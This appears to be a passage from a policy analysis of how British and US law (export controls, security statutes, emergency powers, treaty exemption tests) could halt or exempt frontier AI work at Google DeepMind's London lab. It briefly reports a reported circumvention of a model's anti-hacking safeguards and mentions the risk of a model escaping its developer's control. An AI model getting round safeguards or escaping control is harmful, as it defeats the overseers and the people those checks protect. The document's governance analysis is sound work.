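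The Act also covers transfers of assets, including software, algorithms and other information with economic value. Ministers first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a Chinese company to use technology for cameras that process the images they capture. The Act can also cover transfers between companies in the same group. If DeepMind Technologies Limited assigned a valuable patent or the rights in a model to GDM Holding LLC, ministers could review the transfer even though Alphabet owns both companies.

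But the Act applies only when someone gains control of an asset, which includes gaining a right to use it more than before. If Google LLC already owned a model and copied its weights from Hertfordshire to Iowa, it would gain no new right, so ministers would have nothing to review. They also could not use the Act against research whose results belonged to an American company from the start.

Ministers would also need to show that the transfer itself created a risk to national security. Alphabet has owned the lab since 2014 and is based in an allied country. It would be hard to argue that moving a patent between its companies made Britain less safe, unless the pledge had changed what Britain regarded as a threat.

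Export controls look more useful. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control the transfer of technology from Britain by any means, including email, and it covers some technical help that British people and companies give abroad. Ministers can impose controls to carry out Britain's international obligations, so if a restraint agreement required Britain to stop sending frontier AI technology abroad, they could probably ban such transfers by regulation, without a new Act.

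Britain's export control lists cover technologies with both civilian and military uses. In 2024 ministers added some kinds of quantum computer and advanced chip technology, but as of 2025 the lists had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. A standing licence lets exporters send most listed civilian technology to the United States with little paperwork. Ministers would have to add frontier AI to the lists and exclude it from that licence.

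Such a control could badly disrupt the London office. Its researchers share code with colleagues in California and run large experiments on Google's chips, many of which are probably abroad. If sending code to a foreign data centre counted as an export, even when only the sender could read it, much of the office's frontier work would need a licence. This would be true whichever company employed the researchers.

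However, export controls apply only to what leaves the country, so frontier research done entirely in Britain would remain legal. The 2002 Act also protects the ordinary communication of scientific research and the publication of information, unless restricting them is necessary. Google could ask a court to decide whether a message about a new training method counted as ordinary scientific communication. If Google LLC trained Gemini in Ohio without help from London, there would be no British export for ministers to control.

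### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

Unlike Sobel's bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has government support. Ministers introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It strengthens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres. The original version had no clause specifically on AI.

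Ministers proposed powers over AI companies on 19 October 2026, when the bill was in the House of Lords. Smith describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse, while Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* focuses on the government's aim of finding out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing more of them. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

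The two accounts are compatible, because a power can be broad even if ministers first plan only a modest use for it. Smith's claim about foreign companies rests on the bill's rules for "critical suppliers", which Narayan explained to a Commons committee in February (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 12*, 2026). Regulators could designate a supplier if a failure in its systems would have serious knock-on effects for society and the economy. Smith argues that a model's developer could qualify if an energy company or a data centre relied on the model.

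On this reading, Google LLC could come under British rules because a British power company used Gemini, regardless of where Google had trained the model or which company employed the researchers. This route to the American company is more direct than any through DeepMind Technologies Limited.

Using these rules would still be a poor way to carry out a pledge. They exist to protect essential services from cyber attacks and failures, and ministers may use a power only for the purposes Parliament gave it. Ministers might require Google to test Gemini or report an incident, but they could hardly use the same power to forbid Google from training a model in Ohio that no British service had bought. Google could also avoid the rules if it stopped supplying essential services.

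Alex Sobel's earlier amendment to the same bill went further. It could have given ministers powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Britain would then have had a way to stop a dangerous model at Waltham Cross, but not development in the United States. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted the lack of a power to halt deployment among the gaps in the law.

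Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance for members of either House to examine the government's AI clause. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it and to add a commitment to review whether government services should come under its rules.

### What Britain could enforce on its own territory

Britain has more power over Google than the committee implied when it observed that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The training is outside that reach, but Google has staff, buildings and customers in Britain, so it could not ignore a British regulator as easily as a company with none of these. The American message board 4chan, for example, refused to pay when Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, fined it £20,000 in October 2025.

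ControlAI's draft allows a fine of up to 10% of the offender's worldwide turnover, or £18 million if that is more, so the maximum depends on which company is fined. For DeepMind Technologies Limited, it would be about £132 million based on the company's 2024 accounts, less than its profit for that year. For Alphabet, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, it would be $35 billion.

Collecting the larger sum would be difficult. English law treats each company in a group as a separate legal person, so a court that fined Google LLC could seize its property, including any shares in English companies, but could not take money from those companies' bank accounts. If a court seized DeepMind Technologies Limited, the company would also be worth much less than its accounts suggest, because Alphabet is its only customer and could stop buying. Parliament could make the British subsidiaries liable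 for the parent's fine, as competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiaries as a single business.

Britain would have most power over individuals in London. ControlAI's draft allows a life sentence for the most serious offences, and people who take part in a company's offence can be guilty too. Few researchers would risk prison for an employer. British police could also easily arrest Hassabis, who is based in London.

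The executives who run Gemini are in California. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, and frontier training would be legal in an exempt United States. Sundar Pichai and Koray Kavukcuoglu could ignore a British arrest warrant as long as they avoided Britain and any other country willing to hand them over.

Britain's remaining option would be to restrict Google's sales. Under the Online Safety Act, a court can order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a service that breaks the rules. Parliament could create similar orders for AI models and extend them to Google's other products to put more pressure on the company.

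Google would then have to compare the value of its British business with that of frontier AI. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together provided 29% of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, and Britain's part of that must be much smaller. Gemini now supports Google's products in every country where the company operates. If Britain banned only Gemini, Google would probably withdraw it from the country and continue training. A threat to Search and advertising as well would be much harder to dismiss, but if Britain carried it out, much of the harm would fall on British businesses and the public.

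## How American law reaches the lab and its London staff

The American government would not have to threaten Google's sales to enforce a restraint, because Google LLC, the executives who run Gemini and probably most of the chips that train it are in the United States. Federal agents can search a data centre there, and a judge can jail a manager who defies a court order. But no American law clearly lets the government stop a private company from training a model. The laws it has used so far govern who may receive American technology, and they could cut off the London office's access to that technology without stopping a training run.

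### Orders to the parent company

An order to Google LLC could change the work in London without mentioning Britain. If the US government barred Google LLC from developing a certain model, Google would stop buying research on it from DeepMind Technologies Limited and close the London staff's accounts on the machines that trained it. If the British company's two directors objected, Google could replace them.

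American law sometimes makes parent companies responsible for what their foreign subsidiaries do. A 2012 statute extended most of the embargo on Iran to foreign companies that Americans own or control, and it penalises the American parent for a breach. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from investing in Chinese developers of certain AI models, including any trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rules also require American companies to take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies they control from making such investments.

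A law on frontier training could use similar wording to require Google to prevent DeepMind Technologies Limited from conducting any run in Britain that Google could not legally conduct in Ohio. Without such wording, an American order might not cover a run at Waltham Cross, because American courts, like British ones, presume that a statute applies only at home unless the legislature indicates otherwise.

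If the researchers left Alphabet for a British start-up, the United States could no longer influence them through the company. American export rules could still affect them, because those rules apply to chips, software and technical knowledge regardless of who holds them.

### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An engineer in California who emails a file to a colleague in London has exported it. If the colleague forwards it to Singapore, that is a re-export, and the American rules still apply because the file came from the United States.

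The rules also cover some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can fall under American control if the factory used certain American technology or equipment. Factories in Taiwan use such equipment to make Google's TPUs, so BIS can regulate a TPU shipped directly from Taiwan to Hertfordshire. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it rewrote other controls in November 2026.

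If Google releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something, and a release can be a conversation, a shared document or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. American citizens, permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign nationals. In London, showing an American chip design to a Chinese colleague can likewise count as a re-export to China.

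Most exports need no licence. The requirement depends on whether the item is on BIS's control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The list includes advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and the technology for designing and making them. BIS rates a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and its strictest category begins at 4,800. Google's Ironwood TPU performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is 36,912.

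The list has no general entry for training code or model weights. The rules don't cover information that a developer publishes, which limits what they can do about openly released models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

American export controls are lenient towards Britain. In April 2024 the United States dropped its licence requirements for most listed items going to Britain and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact. For some of the rest, exporters can use the Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception if the recipient agrees in writing to its conditions. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to China, Russia and many other countries, and since 19 November 2026 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil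 and Thailand, but not to Britain. Google can therefore install TPUs at Waltham Cross and share ordinary training code with London without US government approval, though it must still check the nationality of staff who see chip designs.

The November rule limits that freedom by requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined rating of 12 million, equivalent to about 325 Ironwood TPUs. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers a later change of use, so a data centre cannot avoid it by finding Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

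BIS could write a similar rule about training runs instead of Chinese customers. It could then restrict frontier training in Britain even by a company with no American owner, as long as that company depended on chips the rules covered. The United States has more control over training in Britain than Britain has over training in the United States.

American citizens in the London office are harder for BIS to control. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many American engineers there stopped work. But Congress has limited this power to purposes such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence, so it would not cover ordinary research on Gemini.

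### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

For a few months it looked as if Gemini's weights would need their own export licence. The Biden administration published BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, according to BIS, added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". This control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, and exempted weights the developer had published.

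The rule also extended the foreign direct product idea to model weights. If a company trained a large enough model in Britain on chips that BIS controlled, the weights would have come under American export law as soon as they existed. The rule had exceptions for Britain and other close allies, which depended on where the recipient had its headquarters.

The main compliance date for the AI Diffusion Rule was 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

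A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained law while the government declined to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the announcement counted as a rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

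The rule of 19 November 2026 formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on "super intelligence" chips, the administration's new name for AI chips. The rule has nothing to do with the superintelligence that Browne and Sobel want to ban.

The United States therefore has detailed rules about chips but no general rules about model weights. The Commerce Department had nonetheless found a way to control a model without a published rule.

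### The letter that locked out Anthropic's foreign staff

On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary scheme for AI companies to work with the government before releasing frontier models. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

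Officials worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the problem narrow and said rival models already on the market could find the same software flaws. The company still complied. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

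A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

BIS often sends such "is-informed" letters, which tell one company privately that certain exports need a licence. They usually concern chips or chipmaking equipment for particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for a letter covering every foreign national in the world. The letter relied on the department's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

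Lawyers disagree about whether those grounds were enough, mainly because Anthropic's users send the model questions over the internet and get answers back without receiving the model itself. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS currently lacks that power.

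A further objection, published in Harvard Law Review, is that a chatbot's answers should not count as a controlled release even if, as the department might argue, users can learn enough from them to copy the model, a technique called distillation. The export rules already treat finished programs this way. Giving one to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

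In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nonetheless considered the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a lawsuit to overturn the order by an American legal technology company with developers in Canada. Such lawsuits are difficult because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging agencies in court.

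The objection about remote access is stronger for customers than for Google DeepMind's researchers. A customer sees only Gemini's answers, but a researcher in London may read its source code, discuss its training methods or handle its weights. If the department required a licence for Gemini's code and technology, sharing them with the London staff would clearly be an export.

A letter like the one sent to Anthropic, if addressed to Google LLC, could cut most of the London office off from Gemini in an evening. It would also cover foreign nationals in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to check whether affiliates had access and whether automated tools were passing requests to the models. At Google, those tools would include any coding assistant in London that relied on the restricted version of Gemini.

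But American citizens and permanent residents could go on training the model in Ohio, because an export control governs where technology goes and who receives it, not whether a company may create it at home. The letter would affect Gemini much as a British ban on participation would, removing London from the project without ending it.

The administration still sees export controls as a useful way to discipline developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made that claim in October.

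### Could a president stop a training run, or order one?

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the most likely source of such a power. It lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of its other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

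Presidents have used the Act mostly to obtain goods. Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. That year the federal emergency agency also used the Act's allocation power to stop companies from exporting masks and gloves without its approval. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order did not let officials forbid a run, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

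The Act would fairly clearly cover an order for Google to supply computing or an existing version of Gemini to the Pentagon, but less clearly an order to train a new model. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, although the department can direct otherwise. Lawyers argued about this in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. A government lawyer could argue that a modified model is the same product on different terms, and the company could reply that it was being forced to invent a new one.

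To stop a run, officials would need the allocation power. The regulations let them issue a directive making a company stop producing something or use its facilities for another purpose, but only when supplies are too short to meet defence needs in a less disruptive way. Officials could cite Pichai's remark that Google was short of computing to support a claim that the Pentagon needed the chips. If their real reason was that the model looked dangerous, a court might conclude that they were using a law about shortages to regulate safety. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authorisation from Congress.

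The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader in some ways. After declaring an emergency over a largely foreign threat, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Most American sanctions rest on this law, and presidents used it to keep export controls in force between 2001 and 2018, after the main statute lapsed.

A training run in Ohio by an American company is mainly a domestic affair, but London's involvement could supply the foreign interest. If DeepMind Technologies Limited had a contract to work on the model or owned part of the resulting technology, the president could at least try to block that transaction. The risk that China would steal the weights would also count as a foreign threat. The risk that a model might escape its American developer's control would be much harder to describe as one.

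The 1977 Act also prevents the president from restricting the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception in blocking Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Google could argue that the exception covers research papers and perhaps code. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, so the courts may reject an ambitious new use of it.

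Google could object to either statute on free speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but advises that any licensing system include speech protections anyway.

A president therefore has a weak legal case for halting a private run on safety grounds, and a somewhat better one for obtaining computing for defence. But Google might obey a doubtful order rather than fight it. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models to only a small group of partners at the government's request. HSF Kramer (2026) questioned how voluntary the new scheme for reviewing models could be after the government had imposed controls on a company that cooperated with it.

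The courts have not made resistance look safe either. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But in September a divided appeals court in Washington decided that national security justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Google also has classified contracts that it could lose.

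### California's law and the bills in Congress

California regulates frontier developers more directly than the federal government does. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In addition, they must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

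A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Alphabet could not avoid the stricter duties by moving Gemini to a subsidiary with no sales, because Alphabet's revenue would still count.

If Google LLC trains Gemini, however, it is the developer and the duties under SB 53 fall on it. DeepMind Technologies Limited does not acquire them merely by belonging to the same group. California also cannot use SB 53 to forbid a training run. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly Alphabet's revenue every minute and a half in 2024.

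Several federal proposals would override state laws like this one. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists Google DeepMind among the labs that would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

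The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, senators were negotiating a stronger draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the blocking power as applying to releases. Google could presumably still finish a training run and use the model internally, so the power would apply too late to enforce a cap like MIRI's. The narrower American bills to ban superintelligence would restrict development itself.

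None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers, while Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

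### A run in Ohio with designers in London

Suppose Congress has passed a law allowing the Commerce Department to forbid training runs, including those by foreign companies that Americans control. Google LLC is preparing a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in Ohio. Thirty researchers in London have written part of the training code and will monitor the run remotely. The department orders Google LLC not to start the run.

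Google LLC must keep the machines idle. If it disobeys, the department can ask a court for an injunction, and federal agents can enter the building. The American government does not have to contact anyone in Britain, because the London researchers' managers withdraw their access to the TPUs and Google stops paying DeepMind Technologies Limited for work on the run.

An equivalent British order would forbid the run and any participation in it from British territory. The thirty researchers would have to stop, but Google could give their work to colleagues in California and start the run late.

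| | American order | British order |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Ohio | Federal agents can shut it down | British inspectors cannot enter |
| Google LLC | Must stop, or face penalties at home | Can finish the run, at the risk of penalties against its British property |
| London researchers | Google withdraws their access and their project | Must stop, or face prosecution |
| American researchers | Must stop | Can continue |
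| Moving the run to Google's site at Waltham Cross | Google LLC must not do it, or let a subsidiary do it | British inspectors can prevent it |
| London researchers doing similar work for an independent British lab | Usually outside the order, though export rules may cover their chips and any controlled code | Forbidden |

The delay caused by a British order would depend on how hard the thirty researchers were to replace, and a ban on sharing what they knew would lengthen the delay.

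Britain would have the stronger order only if the researchers left Google. They could take their general skills to a British company with its own chips. The United States could not arrest them in London, and it could not have them extradited if their work was legal in Britain. It could try to cut off the company's supply of new chips, but it would need Britain's help to stop the researchers from using the chips the company already had.

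## Whether an American exemption would cover the London lab

Suppose instead that a restraint agreement lets the United States continue with frontier AI and requires Britain to stop, so Washington has no objection to the run in Ohio. Whether the thirty researchers in London may keep working on the run depends on what the exemption applies to, which could be a company, its owner, a data centre, the people who do the work or the person who directs them. No published treaty draft contains such an exemption, so the drafters would have to choose.

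### Five possible tests

| The exemption attaches to | Result for the lab | Main uncertainty | How a firm could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Google LLC passes; DeepMind Technologies Limited fails | Which company counts as the developer, and which one employs the London researchers | Put the contracts and staff into an American company with a London branch |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | The whole lab passes, because Alphabet is in California | Whether "headquarters" means the registered address or the place where the executives work | Sell itself to an American company, or create an American parent |
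| Location of compute | Runs in the United States pass; runs at Waltham Cross fail | Where Google trains each model, and how to treat a run split between countries | Train in the United States and connect foreign staff over a network |
| Location of the people | Staff in California pass; staff in London fail | How much London work would disqualify a project | Move the most important staff, or send them on long visits |
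| Who directs the work | The lab passes, because Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sundar Pichai work in California | Whether "directing" means managing the budget or making the technical decisions | Appoint a manager in the United States |

The London office could continue its frontier work if the exemption depended on where Alphabet is headquartered or who directs the lab, but would have to stop if it depended on where the researchers work. Tests based on incorporation or compute would exempt only some of the lab's work.

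The tests also differ in how hard they are for a firm to pass. While Demis Hassabis ran Gemini from London, until 2025, the lab might well have failed a test of who directs the work. Google has since changed that result through appointments, without closing the London office. Changing the employer named in a contract is also fairly easy. Moving a thousand researchers and their families to California would be harder, and some of them would resign rather than move.

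A drafter who wanted the British pledge to have some effect would therefore prefer tests based on where the chips and people are, though these are harder to write because almost every large Google project involves several offices.

### What the Diffusion Rule did with headquarters

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has since mostly repealed, shows how a headquarters test can work. Its main exception for allies let exporters send advanced chips without a licence to recipients in certain places. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* lists nineteen of these places, including Britain and the United States.

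Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that, even in those places, the exception did not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside them. A Chinese company, for example, could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in London.

DeepMind Technologies Limited would have qualified for the exception because it is in Britain and its ultimate parent is in California. If the Commerce Department had removed Britain from the exception's country list, the company would no longer have qualified, despite its American parent. The headquarters test excluded some companies in allied countries from the exception, but did not extend it to American subsidiaries everywhere.

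The rule also applied the test to training. BIS told cloud providers to treat helping to train a very large model as a warning sign if the customer's ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed places. It reasoned that weights are digital and the customer would probably transfer them to its home country.

A separate part of the rule was closer to an exemption for a firm. It let an approved American cloud company build data centres in most countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, the company had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. An AI treaty could similarly exempt Alphabet while capping how much it trained abroad.

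The comparison works less well for research. Export officials wanted to know whom they could trust with a chip, and the parent's headquarters is a reasonable guide to which government could force a company to hand the chip over. A restraint agreement is supposed to stop certain work, and Alphabet's headquarters in California does not show where anyone does that work. Officials can also stop a shipment of chips more easily than the dozens of small code changes that a researcher in London may send colleagues in California in a day.

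"Headquarters" would need a definition too. When the medical device company Medtronic took over an Irish firm in 2015, it moved its legal headquarters to Dublin and kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis. A British AI start-up could have a parent company in Delaware and all its researchers in London. If the registered address decided the matter, companies could avoid the British pledge by registering their parent company abroad.

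### Three cases

In the first case, London researchers design a training run that Google LLC carries out in Ohio. In the second, the London office works only on better training methods and never handles a frontier model. In the third, Google LLC trains a model at Waltham Cross, and engineers in California operate the machines remotely.

| Test | London designs a run in Ohio | London improves training methods | Google LLC trains at Waltham Cross |
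|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Exempt, if Google LLC counts as the developer | Not exempt, if DeepMind Technologies Limited counts as the researcher | Exempt |
| Parent's headquarters | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Compute | Exempt | Unclear, because there may be no large run | Not exempt |
| People | The London part is not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt, apart from any work by British staff |
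| Direction | Exempt | Exempt, if managers in California choose the projects | Exempt |

If London researchers helped design a Gemini run in Ohio, only the test based on people would clearly cause a problem, and the drafters would still have to decide what failing it meant. The London researchers might have to stop while the run continued, or the whole run might lose its exemption because some of its designers were in Britain. Google could avoid the second outcome by removing thirty people from a project with thousands of contributors. Either rule would push London out of Gemini while the Ohio run went ahead.

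A test based on people would also need a rule about travel. Suppose a researcher who lives in Hackney spends three months a year in California and does all her work on the training run there. She would pass a test based on where she does that work but fail one based on where she lives. A residence rule would be harder for Google to get around, but it would require Britain to stop its residents from doing work abroad that is legal there.

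The London lab could make a large difference to frontier AI by improving training methods, without breaking any limit on training runs. Suppose its researchers find a method that needs a third as much computation for the same result, and test it in experiments of 10^21 operations each, a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require anyone to report a run. Google LLC then uses the method in a run of 10^26 operations in Ohio and gets a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10^26.

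Whether the London lab may run these experiments depends on whether the British pledge covers research. An exemption for American data centres doesn't settle the question, because the experiments would be legal anywhere. The MIRI draft covers research, but it distinguishes "controlled" research, which a government must monitor, from "prohibited" research, which it must stop. If the treaty's technical body put the London work in the controlled category, the researchers could continue under supervision and Google could still use their results in Ohio.

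Four of the five tests would largely exempt a training run at Waltham Cross, even though a frontier run on British soil is the clearest example of what Britain promised to prevent. Only the test based on the chips' location would deny the exemption, which is the result most people would expect.

Google might also train a model in Ohio and then adapt it at Waltham Cross for a British customer. That work could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 operations on further training, which 160 H100 chips could reach in about a week. If the exemption applied to the model, Google could argue that the model stayed exempt wherever the company adapted it. If the exemption applied to the data centre in Ohio, the work in Britain would be a British training run, subject to the limit.

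### Alphabet's permission and Britain's duty

A treaty exemption for the United States means only that the American government breaks no promise by allowing frontier AI development. It gives American companies no right to do that work in other countries, though Alphabet's lawyers might argue that Britain should not stop an American company that the agreement allows to continue. Similarly, a company licensed to grow cannabis in Canada would still commit an offence by growing it in Kent without a British licence.

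Under the MIRI draft, each member must prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". If negotiators added an exemption for the United States, Britain's duty would stay the same. Waltham Cross and the London office are within Britain's borders whoever owns them, so Britain would have to stop the forbidden work in both places.

The negotiators could change this, and small differences in wording would matter a great deal:

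- *The limits do not apply to the United States.* Britain must still stop Alphabet from training at Waltham Cross. If the limits cover research, it must stop the London researchers too.
- *The limits do not apply to companies with their headquarters in the United States.* This takes Alphabet's work out of the ban for every member. Britain no longer has a treaty duty to stop it, but Parliament may still choose to.
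- *No member may impede exempt work, wherever it takes place.* If the exemption covers Alphabet as a company, Britain would now break the treaty by closing down the London office's frontier research.

Only the last version would give the United States grounds to complain if Britain stopped the London lab. Even then, Alphabet could not rely on the clause in a British court unless Parliament had put it into British law.

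If Britain made its pledge separately, as a public declaration, the American exemption would not affect it. The declaration's wording would determine what Britain had to stop, and ministers could choose whether to include an exception for Alphabet.

### American bombs on allied soil

NATO's nuclear sharing is a test case for how far a state can go in hosting something it has promised not to have. The United States is thought to keep about a hundred nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All five have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them. Most also train their own pilots to drop the bombs in a war.

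The American explanation depends on custody. American troops guard the bombs, and nobody can arm them without codes that the United States holds. The treaty forbids transferring weapons or control over them, and in the American view neither happens in peacetime. The United States held that the treaty would no longer apply if a general war began and the president released the bombs to allied pilots.

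American officials showed this interpretation to the Soviet Union before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Soviet officials did not object. Many non-aligned states have since argued that the arrangement breaks the treaty, and China and Russia have criticised it. Russia nonetheless cited the American practice in 2023 when it announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

An AI agreement could apply the same idea to model weights. Google could keep an exempt model on servers at Waltham Cross that only staff in the United States could unlock, and Britain could say that it hosted the model without possessing it. That might satisfy a ban on holding frontier weights and still let British customers use Gemini.

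The custody argument would not help the researchers. The Belgian government can plausibly say that it has no nuclear weapons of its own because a bomb in a vault in Belgium sits unused in peacetime, but researchers in London have to use and change the model to do their jobs. The argument also does not allow a host country to manufacture a bomb, which the treaty forbids separately, and developing a model is much closer to manufacturing a bomb than to storing one.

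Custody also protects objects better than knowledge. Belgium no longer has a bomb once American troops take it home, but the London researchers would still know how they trained the model after Google withdrew the weights from Britain. The American government would also find it harder to claim that it had kept control throughout, because it employs the guards at the air bases but not Google's engineers.

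The history suggests settling the interpretation before anyone signs. The American reading of the treaty has survived more than fifty years of criticism partly because the other main negotiator knew about it in advance. If Britain planned to let the London lab contribute to American models, it would be better to tell the other members during the negotiations than to let them find out later from a technical report's list of contributors.

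### The treaties written for Urenco

Urenco enriches uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It uses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The same technology can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so governments have controlled it closely from the beginning.

Like Google DeepMind, Urenco works in countries with different rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows Britain to have nuclear weapons but forbids Germany and the Netherlands to have them. Urenco's parent company is English. Its *Governance* states that the British government ultimately holds a third of the shares, the Dutch government a third and two German utilities the rest.

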